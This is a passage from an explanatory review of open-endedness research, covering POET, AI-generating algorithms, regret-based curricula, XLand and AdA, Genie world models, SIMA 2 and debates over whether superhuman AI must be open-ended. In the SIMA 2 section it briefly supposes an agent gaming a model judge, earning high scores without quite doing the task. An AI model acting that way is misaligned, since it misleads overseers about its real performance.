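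Wang and colleagues expect even Enhanced POET to run out of new challenges eventually, since a walker with a fixed body can cross only so many kinds of ground. They attribute this limit to the obstacle courses and consider the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". They may be right, but testing the claim would require an unlimited space of problems, and trying to create one has been a large part of open-endedness research since Tierra.

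### AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, makes POET part of a larger plan. He describes most AI research as a "manual" path to general AI (roughly, AI at least as smart as people). Researchers on this path discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and somebody must later fit them together. Clune lists dozens of candidate blocks, such as kinds of memory and methods of exploration, and suspects that combining them could take an effort like the Apollo program. His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn both the blocks and how to arrange them by itself.

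The plan has three pillars. The first is to search automatically for a neural network's architecture, meaning how its parts connect. The second is to learn the learning algorithm. An outer process trains a network on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones, much as evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime. Somebody still has to supply those tasks, so the third pillar is to generate the training environments automatically. Clune considers this pillar the hardest and least studied. POET was his group's first attempt at it.

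Clune's first argument for the plan comes from the history of machine learning, mainly computer vision. Programmers first wrote vision systems by hand. Later they designed detectors for features such as edges and textures, and let software learn how to combine them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the whole task from images and did it better. Clune expects learned parts to replace hand-designed ones in the learning methods themselves too. This had already started by 2019, since an automated search had found the architecture with the best results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

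His second argument is that evolution, a simple process with no understanding of intelligence, has already produced the human mind, which makes it "the only approach that we are certain can work". Evolution also generated its own problems as it went. For example, gazelles created an opportunity for cheetahs.

Clune thinks that aiming directly for general intelligence would fail. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, in which someone tries to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. The tests could not guide the selection until something about as intelligent as a child already existed. Clune would instead generate an ever larger set of problems and solutions, expecting that general AI will eventually appear among the solutions and that people will recognize it.

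He thinks the AI-generating path is more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, though he is highly uncertain. He also considers it the more dangerous of the two. He expects the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term, and he would pursue both paths even after one had succeeded, because people would learn something different about intelligence from each.

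Progress since 2019 doesn't fit either path neatly. People designed the architecture of today's foundation models, but a few simple parts and a lot of computation have achieved much more than one would expect from Clune's long list of building blocks. Clune had allowed for this, writing that if a few basic principles turned out to be enough, the result would look more like his approach than like manual engineering, so his forecast is hard to judge. Since foundation models learned mainly from what people had already written, their success is weak evidence for the third pillar.

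The third pillar also has a gap, which Clune acknowledges. A sufficiently flexible generator could produce any environment, but most would be useless for learning, so the generator needs its own reward. Clune says he doesn't know what that reward should be. His most promising idea is to reward an environment if agents trained on earlier ones learn it faster than beginners do, and if it still has something to teach them. Later researchers tried other answers, including regret-based curricula, which favor tasks where an agent falls well short of what is achievable, and Genie, which learns to simulate whole worlds. In all these proposals, people still set the standard for a good problem, so even a system that invents every problem it works on could lack self-direction at level 3.

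Clune distinguishes general AI from open-endedness. An AI-generating algorithm could have a fixed target, such as passing the Turing test, and stop once it succeeded. An open-ended system could compose new kinds of music forever without becoming generally intelligent. His argument therefore supports having a system generate its own problems more strongly than it supports having it do so forever.

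### How much evolution proves

Evolution shows that a blind process can produce intelligence, but not that it usually does. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, even if that happened on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. If Earth was that lucky, rerunning something like evolution on a computer would almost certainly fail. Shulman and Bostrom still conclude that evolution should raise people's confidence in human-level AI. The force of the objection depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence, and the evolutionary record rules out many of the specific ways in which intelligence could have been extremely hard to evolve.

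The computing power required is a separate problem. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much it would take to simulate every nervous system in evolutionary history within one year. They put the number of neurons in the world's insects at about 10²⁴, raised this to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals, and assumed that this many had existed throughout a billion years. Their estimate was between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mostly on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶, and they calculated that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Simulating bodies and surroundings would require still more computing power. Enhanced POET needed 12 days on 750 processor cores for walkers with 84 artificial neurons each, while a fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons.

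Clune accepts that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation, but he is betting that researchers can work out what environments contributed to evolution and save many orders of magnitude by reproducing only that. Shulman and Bostrom also expect large savings, but they could not say whether these would amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The computation required could therefore be anywhere from a million operations per second (their lowest estimate less 25 orders of magnitude), which is trivial for a phone, to 10³⁹ (their highest less 5), which is out of reach.

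Clune may also be unable to make some of those savings. Shulman and Bostrom expect them partly because much of evolution involved other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, whereas an engineer could select for intelligence and provide a smooth series of increasingly hard tests. Clune objects to giving bacteria IQ tests on the grounds that nobody knows how to build such a series from the bottom up. If he is right, an open-ended search has to keep many branches that lead nowhere, as evolution did, and nobody yet knows how many it could safely drop.

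## Generated training worlds, from adaptive curricula to world models

Clune's plan needed a rule for deciding which generated environments are worth training on, and in 2019 he didn't have one. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, and much later work has built on it. They called the general problem unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as a grid with a start, a goal and movable blocks, and an algorithm fills in those features to suit the learner's current ability.

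Two older ways of filling them in often fail. Placing blocks at random rarely produces anything like a maze. Rewarding the algorithm for making the learner score badly tends to produce goals that nobody can reach, since those guarantee the lowest score. Dennis and colleagues instead rewarded it for the learner's regret:

regret = best achievable score − learner's score

Suppose a learner earns 100 points for reaching a goal, minus a small penalty for each step, and a generator can offer it three levels.

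| Level | Best achievable score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 95 | 93 | 2 |
| Room with one long wall | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Room with the goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that chose at random would spend two-thirds of the training on the open room and the sealed one, where the learner has almost nothing to gain. One that minimized the learner's score would always choose the sealed room. Maximizing regret selects the room with the wall, because regret is small when the learner already does well and zero when no better score is possible. Once practice raises the learner's score there to 78, regret falls to 2, and the generator has to find something harder.

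The rule also favors the easiest levels the learner can't yet solve. If the learner scores 0 in two rooms, and the best possible score is 80 in one but 55 in the other because its route is longer, regret is higher in the room with the shorter route.

In practice, nobody knows the best achievable score. PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, estimates it with a second learner. One network builds a level, and both learners attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the second learner's best score minus the first learner's average. Training rewards the builder and the second learner for increasing this number, and the first learner for reducing it. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the second learner performs. If both learners always scored 20 in the room with the wall, PAIRED would calculate a regret of 0, even though they could still learn a lot from that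 level.

Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on two difficult, human-designed mazes that the learners had never seen. Those trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40 percent of attempts on one maze and 18 percent on the other. Learners trained against a builder that minimized their score reached it in 10 percent and 0 percent, and those trained on random levels never reached it. A rough stand-in for POET did little better than random levels at teaching longer routes. But the stand-in rewarded its builders only for lowering the learner's score, whereas POET rejects courses that are too hard, so the comparison is weak evidence about POET itself.

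In *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), the program samples levels at random instead of using a builder, and tracks which ones the agent seems to have the most left to learn from. Before each attempt, it decides by chance whether the agent tries a new level or repeats an old one. To score a level, it can use the agent's prediction error, the gap between the reward the agent expected and the reward it got. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) calls this measure simple yet effective. The program also gives some extra weight to levels the agent hasn't tried for a while, since their scores may be out of date.

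Prediction error is only a stand-in for regret, because a level that depends on luck will keep producing errors after the agent has learned everything it can. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) combines prioritized level replay, which it describes as quick to adapt but unable to create levels, with PAIRED, which it describes as creative but slow. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses prioritized level replay to choose which levels to repeat.

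### XLand and AdA

DeepMind tried adaptive curricula on a much larger scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D playground that generates the terrain and the games that agents play. Agents trained in generations, each learning partly by imitating the previous generation's best agent. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the held-out tasks, and people could not do those either.

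Two years later, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules that the agent might have to discover for itself. For example, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The team's agent, AdA, got up to six trials at each training task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It kept its memory between trials, so it could experiment in one and use the result in the next. The main single-player agent's training pool held 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

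Most of those tasks would have been too hard or too easy to teach AdA anything, so the team compared two ways of choosing among them. One, a "no-op" filter, compared AdA's scores with those of an agent that did nothing, and accepted a task only if the scores met certain conditions. The other, a version of prioritized level replay, kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA's estimated regret was highest. Both worked much better than random choice, and prioritized level replay worked best, especially when AdA got many trials. The chosen tasks became more complex as training went on, although neither method measured complexity.

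The team then tested AdA without further training. On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, extra trials raised its scores on more than 80 percent of them. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved from trial to trial about as fast as human players did, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA adapted quickly to new combinations of familiar parts, but people solved a few of the hand-designed tasks that it could not. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, which people find easy but which hardly ever came up, even in a pool of 25 billion tasks from XLand's generator.

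Hughes and colleagues consider AdA open-ended for only about a month of training, after which its novelty begins to level off. They attribute this to the size of its neural network and the limited richness of XLand. The Adaptive Agents Team had found that a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, and that simple tasks could limit the benefit of a larger network. Adding more tasks of the same kind would probably have delayed the plateau but not prevented it.

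Researchers have since looked for richer sources of tasks than hand-programmed generators. Some have language models write new environments as code, as in OMNI-EPIC. Google DeepMind has also trained neural networks on video to simulate worlds.

### From video to playable worlds

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what happens next. Genie, Google DeepMind's series of world models, works without the programmed engine that tracks every object and calculates its movement in an ordinary video game. Starting from a scene set by a text description or an image, the model predicts each new picture from the player's key presses and the pictures so far, fast enough for someone to play. As Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains, a player who bumps into a ball can expect it to roll, although nobody programmed it to.

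The first Genie appeared in early 2024. According to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026), it learned from video without any record of the players' inputs, so it had to infer the possible actions from the images. In December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, which turned a single image into a 3D world that a person or AI agent could explore with a keyboard and mouse. The company presented it as a way to train and test agents.

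Genie 3 followed in August 2025. Users could describe a world in words and then change it while exploring, for instance by adding a waterfall. Ball and Spencer say in *Genie 3* that the model makes it possible to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". At launch, however, agents could do little in those worlds except move around. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) also lists complex interactions between several agents as an unsolved problem.

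Wider access came slowly. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced a prototype in January for American subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan. PetaPixel's *Google Unleashes Project Genie, Letting Users Create Virtual Worlds From Still Photos* (2026) reported that each world lasted at most 60 seconds and quoted Google's warning that worlds might not always follow the prompt or real-world physics.

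Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. It generates sound as well as pictures and can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). For complicated requests, a Gemini language model divides the events into steps and monitors the scene to keep them on track. Only selected testers had access at first, but access expanded to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

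### Training an agent inside Genie

The clearest test of Genie as a training ground involves SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) built it by further training a Gemini model, mostly on recordings of people playing. General knowledge alone was not enough, since two Gemini models without this training succeeded at only 3.2 and 7.0 percent of the automatically scored tasks in the training games and simulations.

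The team then had SIMA 2 practice without new human recordings. One Gemini model proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. After several rounds of practice, it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than experienced human players. In a second experiment, Gemini chose the practice tasks. When people then directed the trained agent through the game, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

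SIMA 2 practiced in city scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. The improvement carried over to generated natural scenes where it had not practiced. The tasks there included walking to a red mushroom, and it beat the original agent on most of them.

The ASKA shelter is stronger evidence than the Genie scores, because the game's rules determined whether SIMA 2 had built it. In the Genie experiment, one model generated the world and another judged what happened there. The team had adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores matched human preferences on a small set of videos, but scores would also have risen if the agent had learned behavior the judge rated highly without quite doing the task. The Genie tasks mainly involved finding and reaching things, so such scoring mistakes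 are probably easier to spot there than in tasks such as cooking or repair work.

### Who sets the goal

In PAIRED, people set the learner's goal, which was to reach a goal square, and the builder network generated the mazes it practiced on. AdA had more varied goals, but they all came from a formal language that people had designed, and a filter selected among them. Genie generates an environment but doesn't set a goal. Google says that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*) and that it simulates only what follows from the agent's actions.

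Google DeepMind (2025) describes SIMA 2 as learning new games through "self-directed play", but a separate Gemini model proposes the tasks. The researchers instructed that model to propose achievable tasks and, in ASKA, to focus on skills that advance the game. For the Genie experiment, they also divided the worlds and tasks into training and test sets beforehand. The experiment shows that practice in generated worlds can help an agent, but it doesn't test whether a system could keep choosing useful new worlds for itself.

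Choosing the next maze or ASKA task is self-direction at level 2, still under a rule that the designers wrote. PAIRED can replace a maze that has become too easy, but it has no way to assess whether mazes are still worth studying. PAIRED's designers wrote their rule as a formula, while SIMA 2's designers wrote part of theirs as instructions in ordinary language. A model has more room to interpret the word "achievable" than a subtraction, so it may become harder to tell whether the model is following the designers' standard or supplying its own.

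### What generated worlds leave out

Simulator errors are the most visible problem. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of turning a corner in a castle and returning to find an extra tower, and reports that Google acknowledges objects and details in Genie 4 can drift over time. A visitor might not mind, but an agent training there could learn that looking away from an obstacle makes it disappear. Two minutes of consistency is also very short for longer tasks, since SIMA 2 had an hour to build its shelter.

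A world model also depends on its training data. One trained on video should be better at scenes that people often film than at processes that are rare, invisible or unknown. A large number of worlds also need not contain many different things to learn, as AdA's trouble with tools showed. This limit may also apply to Genie 2, which Google DeepMind described as able to generate an endless variety of environments. Genie covers far more kinds of scenery than XLand did, but the agent in the Genie 3 experiments used this scenery mainly for navigation, while XLand's plainer worlds required agents to work out hidden rules.

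SIMA 2 is some evidence that a simulator can be useful without being perfect. It learned to move around in video games and could then find its way through Genie's photorealistic scenes. Those scenes were also simulated, so the result doesn't show how well the skill would carry over to a physical robot. Julian Togelius of New York University called SIMA 2 an interesting result and kept an open mind about its use in robotics. "The real world is both harder and easier than video games," he said, as quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

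For scientific discovery, the lack of an outside check is more serious. Hughes and colleagues argue that the kind of open-ended system superintelligence requires must create and refute its own explanations "in interaction with a source of evidence". Driving offers such a source. Rivas, Herbert and Segaran (2026), in *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*, say that Genie is helping the driverless-car company Waymo simulate roads, and Waymo can compare a simulated road with a real one. A drug-discovery system that practiced only inside a world model would have no comparable check. The model might show a new compound killing a parasite in a convincing laboratory, but it would do so because such scenes usually end that way in its training data. Someone would still have to test the compound on a real parasite to find out whether it works.

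## The 2024 argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

The demand for a source of evidence is one step in a longer argument, which Hughes and colleagues made at Google DeepMind in a position paper. They don't number its steps, but they are roughly these:

1. ASI can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People, both individually and as a society, gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
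3. ASI must therefore be open-ended too.
4. A model that learns from a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for any observer who can learn the patterns in that dataset.
5. Scaling alone will soon stop improving models that learn from passively collected data. Nobody is likely to find an efficient way to collect, in advance, a dataset that teaches a model to be open-ended.

Conclusion: the fastest path to ASI is to combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms that gather new data as they run.

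### Two inequalities

The definition concerns a system that produces artifacts one after another. An observer who has seen every artifact up to time t tries to predict the one that will appear at a later time T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is the average over any randomness in what the system produces. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

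Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that, no matter when the observer stops watching, every later artifact is eventually followed by a less predictable one. Learnability means that watching for longer always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

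Suppose a builder puts up a row of towers, the first with one floor, the second with two, and so on. The observer expects every future tower to have as many floors as the last one seen, and the loss is the difference between the expected and actual number of floors. After seeing tower 2, the observer expects tower 5 to have two floors, so the loss is three.

| Last tower seen | Loss on tower 5 | Loss on tower 6 | Loss on tower 7 |
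|---|---|---|---|
| Tower 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Tower 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tower 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The loss is always T − t. It increases along each row, so the towers pass the novelty test, and decreases down each column, so they pass the learnability test. The builder is therefore open-ended for this observer. An observer who noticed that each tower is one floor taller than the last would soon predict every future tower perfectly. The loss would be zero, so the towers would fail the novelty test.

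Random noise fails the novelty test for any observer. Someone watching television static can gradually learn its statistics, so a longer history helps for a while, but later frames are no harder to predict on average than earlier ones because the same process produces them all. Repeatedly switching to random, unrelated channels fails the learnability test. Each switch may bring a surprise, but the earlier channels give no clue to the next one. These cases matter in practice because a program whose only reward is for encountering surprising data can get stuck watching noise.

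Taken literally, the learnability condition requires every additional artifact to improve the prediction of every later one, so a laboratory that published a single irrelevant paper would fail it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this is too strict and suggest a weaker version, in which a longer history only has to be likely to improve the prediction.

The novelty condition can hold even when each new output differs less from the one before. Suppose a system builds towers 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75 meters tall, and continues so that each closes half the remaining distance to 100 meters but none ever reaches it. An observer who has seen only the first tower and expects the rest to be the same height will be wrong by 25 meters, then 37.5, then 43.75. These errors keep growing, so novelty holds, and seeing more towers reduces them, so learnability holds too.

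### A rival definition

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) had already described similar cases in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. Under their simpler definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something the observer counts as new. Such a process must therefore produce infinitely many different things. An agent that counts to higher and higher numbers would qualify, and so would one that aims for higher and higher speeds that approach but never reach its maximum.

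Hughes and colleagues consider their own definition more precise because it excludes static, in which every frame can count as new. But if the observer is simple enough, the definition still admits both trivial cases, counting (the first row of towers) and speed (the second). Sigaud and colleagues suggest a more demanding observer, or a requirement that the process also generate new kinds of goals. The counting agent would then have to move on to one new activity after another, though they admit that even a series of new activities could be trivial.

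Their definition allows goals to come from the environment, from the agent alone, or from the agent with suggestions from others. The co-authors include Oudeyer and Colas, who build agents that set their own goals. The paper warns that such agents may keep choosing from the same small set of goals, and that finding new ones is harder without outside help.

### The observer's standard

Hughes and colleagues want artifacts that are valuable to people, so they give human observers priority. In one of their examples, a research student follows another laboratory's papers and cares about a new method but not the choice of font. The loss function brings interestingness into the definition by counting only errors about things the student wants to learn. The observer must choose the loss function without knowing the system. Otherwise, the student could leave the papers unread, invent a separate line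 of research, and credit the laboratory with it.

The standard of judgment therefore belongs to the observer, and the system doesn't have to choose it or even have any information about it. A system with no self-direction at level 3 can be fully open-ended under this definition. In the paper's account, a system can also be its own observer, as AlphaGo was when it played against itself and learned from the surprises. The paper calls an observer whose feedback improves the system a "proxy observer", and people can still write the standard that the proxy uses.

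The last choice is the time horizon. A system is infinitely open-ended if it passes both tests however long the observer watches, and finitely open-ended if it passes them only up to some limit. The observer's memory can set that limit. For example, someone reading harder and harder Wikipedia articles will keep finding new things that make sense in light of earlier ones until their memory fills up. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule.

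### Verdicts on existing systems

| System | Artifacts | Verdict | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Successive versions of its play | Open-ended | Covers only Go |
| AdA | Successive versions of the agent | Open-ended for about a month of training | Range of tasks and size of network |
| POET | Walkers paired with obstacle courses | Open-ended for now | Ends when walkers can cross every possible course |
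| Foundation model with fixed training data | Its outputs | Not open-ended | An observer can learn the patterns in the data |

AlphaGo counts as open-ended because it made winning moves that professionals considered very unlikely, and people who studied its play got better at beating it. POET's random changes create unfamiliar courses, but each change is small, so the courses that a new one descends from are good predictors of what it will be like.

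Hughes and colleagues also applied their argument about static to foundation models. If a model could learn the patterns in its training data, a suitable observer could learn them too, and then only noise would remain unpredictable. People may still find the model endlessly surprising because nobody can remember that much text. The researchers thought its limits became visible in narrower areas, such as tasks that require planning.

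They sketch four overlapping routes from such models to open-ended ones:

- Reinforcement learning, with a foundation model guiding exploration toward things a person would find new and interesting.
- Self-improvement, in which a model tests its own abilities, finds weaknesses, and produces new training data to fix them.
- Task generation, which keeps adjusting problems to the learner, possibly inside a world model or on the internet.
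- Evolutionary algorithms, in which language models propose meaningful changes to text or code and help select the results. FunSearch, which evolved programs that represent new mathematical knowledge, is an example.

The paper mentions agents that set their own goals as a possible extension of reinforcement learning. It can't require them under its own definition of open-endedness, because AlphaGo meets that definition with a fixed reward. AlphaGo is a limited example, though, because the rules of Go make it much easier to find moves that are both new and learnable. Go also has a finite number of positions, so AlphaGo could not keep improving forever, and an observer who already knew the perfect strategy would find none of its play new. AlphaGo therefore shows that a system with a fixed goal can keep inventing for a long time in a narrow field, which is less than ASI would need.

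### Does broad ability require endless invention?

The argument's weakest step is the inference from doing many tasks to inventing forever. If developers froze a system that was better than any human at surgery, translation, contract law and proving theorems, it would still fit the paper's description of ASI, but an observer with enough memory might eventually learn everything there was to learn from its work.

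A system seems to need to make discoveries to be superhuman across a wide range of tasks, because discovery is one of the things people do. But it only has to outperform any individual human, and each scientist makes a limited number of discoveries in one career. A system that outperformed every scientist for 50 years and then ran out of ideas would still have done something no human could match. In the paper's terms, it would be finitely open-ended with a horizon of 50 years.

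Human society, over many generations, keeps inventing with no foreseeable end. If ASI means something that can match all of that, it must be open-ended, but only because the definition requires it. The more modest conclusion that ASI would have to keep making discoveries for a very long time is easier to defend, and it may be all that anyone planning to build ASI needs.

### When people can no longer follow

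The definition causes a second difficulty once a system becomes much more capable than its observers. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an average player watching AlphaZero, AlphaGo's more general successor. Its play becomes new to this player earlier in training than to an expert. Later, its style becomes so unusual that the player can't work out how to learn from it, so AlphaZero stops being open-ended for that player.

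Suppose an ASI designs aircraft that fly better every year, but no engineer can work out why, and studying 100 designs doesn't help anyone predict the next. The designs would fail the learnability test. Since the paper's conclusion calls for artifacts that are new and learnable "for a human observer", this system would be superhuman without being open-ended in the required sense.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" responds to the problem by requiring that a system worth building help its human observers keep up, perhaps by teaching them. This is a sensible aim, but it turns the claim that ASI must be open-ended into a claim about what kind of ASI people should want. The paper could instead let a more capable observer decide whether a system is open-ended, and it notes that an ASI with a better memory might consider itself open-ended long after people had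 stopped doing so. That would rescue the claim about ASI, but the system's open-endedness would no longer guarantee that people learn anything from it.

### The plateau forecast

The paper's most testable claim is that improving foundation models on passive data "by scaling alone will soon plateau". In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn from a large body of data. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

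The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a short piece of text) that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). A lower score is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40, and 47 percent for the correct next token.

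Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's loss figures on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had tested 13 models on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

For a while, the forecast looked accurate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. But the flat period may not have been a natural limit. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once.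 If so, the sudden drop in loss is partly OpenAI catching up, and it may not continue at the same rate.

The measurement is also in doubt, because the test set is small and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. However, Anthropic's loss has been falling too, according to the curve its chief science officer published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The forecast was wrong as a prediction that pretraining would soon stop improving.

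OpenAI's chart doesn't settle the claim about "scaling alone", because it plots loss against time without separating the effects of size, method and data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate method from data by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient. If the same holds for the largest models, much of the progress came from choosing and cleaning data, which is neither pure scaling nor open-ended invention.

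Loss on any fixed test must eventually plateau, because even a perfect model can't predict some of the text. Nobody knows how low the loss can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this uncertainty among the difficulties Pachocki himself names for his plan to use loss as a shared safety limit. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between losses of about 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

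Loss also measures how well a pretrained model predicts other people's artifacts, which is the observer's role in the 2024 definition. Falling loss shows that models are becoming better observers, but it doesn't directly show whether they can keep producing things that are new to someone else, as the definition requires.

### Models that learn from their own attempts

The second half of the forecast was that passive data would not be enough for ASI. The record since 2024 supports this half better than the first, because developers added a great deal of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent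 acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, roughly when reinforcement learning became more common.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much models improve when pretraining loss stays the same. He found that the capability scores of reasoning models with downloadable weights still rose about half as fast as the best scores among such models (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75). He is unsure whether this also applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, passive data and everything that comes after it have both mattered a lot.

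People can still disagree about what the later training contributes. Pachocki thinks most other methods "harness" intelligence that comes from pretraining, while Hughes and colleagues expect open-ended algorithms to give models the ability to uncover new knowledge. Ivanov's estimate doesn't settle the question, because a model would also score higher if it learned to use its existing knowledge better.

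The paper's argument that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended no longer applies to current models trained with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, receives a score, and learns from the attempt. As the model improves, its attempts change, and so does the data it learns from. An observer who knew the original training text perfectly would not know what these attempts would produce.

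This doesn't make the model open-ended. If people supply a fixed list of problems, the model may master them and have nothing more to learn, as AdA nearly did with a much longer list. Agents can also get new information from their surroundings, even after their networks stop changing. An agent running the drug laboratory would read measurements that were in no training set and use them to choose its next experiment. The paper anticipated this in 2024, saying that a model might keep recombining ideas in its context if something outside the model could check the results.

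Whether such agents are open-ended is therefore an empirical question. Hughes and colleagues suggest having people or language models judge novelty and learnability, or training a separate program to predict the artifacts. For mathematics, a researcher could show mathematicians everything a system had proved up to a certain date, ask them to predict its later results, and then repeat this with a longer record. The system would pass for as long as its later results kept getting harder to predict and longer records kept improving the predictions, no matter who had chosen the problems.

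## The case that a system must choose its own goals

Such a test ignores who chose the problems, but some researchers think this determines whether new results will keep coming. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) divides research into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and says that developers of language-model agents have concentrated on the first.

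The argument for letting a system choose its own problems starts from the fact that an agent can exhaust any fixed list of them. If people keep adding to the list, the agent can invent only as fast as they can think of problems, and nobody will ask it to look for something that nobody suspects exists. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) therefore calls training on many tasks necessary but not sufficient for open-ended learning. POET generates new problems automatically, but its generator is separate from the walkers and makes only obstacle courses. Children have no such generator. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) points out that people invent problems for themselves from infancy and judge for themselves whether they have solved them. The learner may also have the best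 information about which problems are slightly too hard for it.

### Rewarding curiosity

An agent that picks its own problems needs some reason to prefer one to another. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding it for curiosity, in work he dates to 1990 and 1991. In the earliest version, a predictor learns to forecast what the agent will observe after each action, and the agent is rewarded when the forecast is wrong, so it seeks out whatever the predictor can't yet forecast.

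An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck on noise, so later versions rewarded learning progress, which is the fall in that error. Schmidhuber (2006) observes in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* that babies and scientists lose interest both in what they can already predict and in what they expect to remain unpredictable.

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber measures progress in bits. The agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Its reward is the saving:

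reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Both numbers refer to the same stored observations. Suppose an agent records a dark room, a screen of static and a swinging pendulum, and then spends some time trying to compress each recording.

| Recording | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 600 | 200 | 400 |

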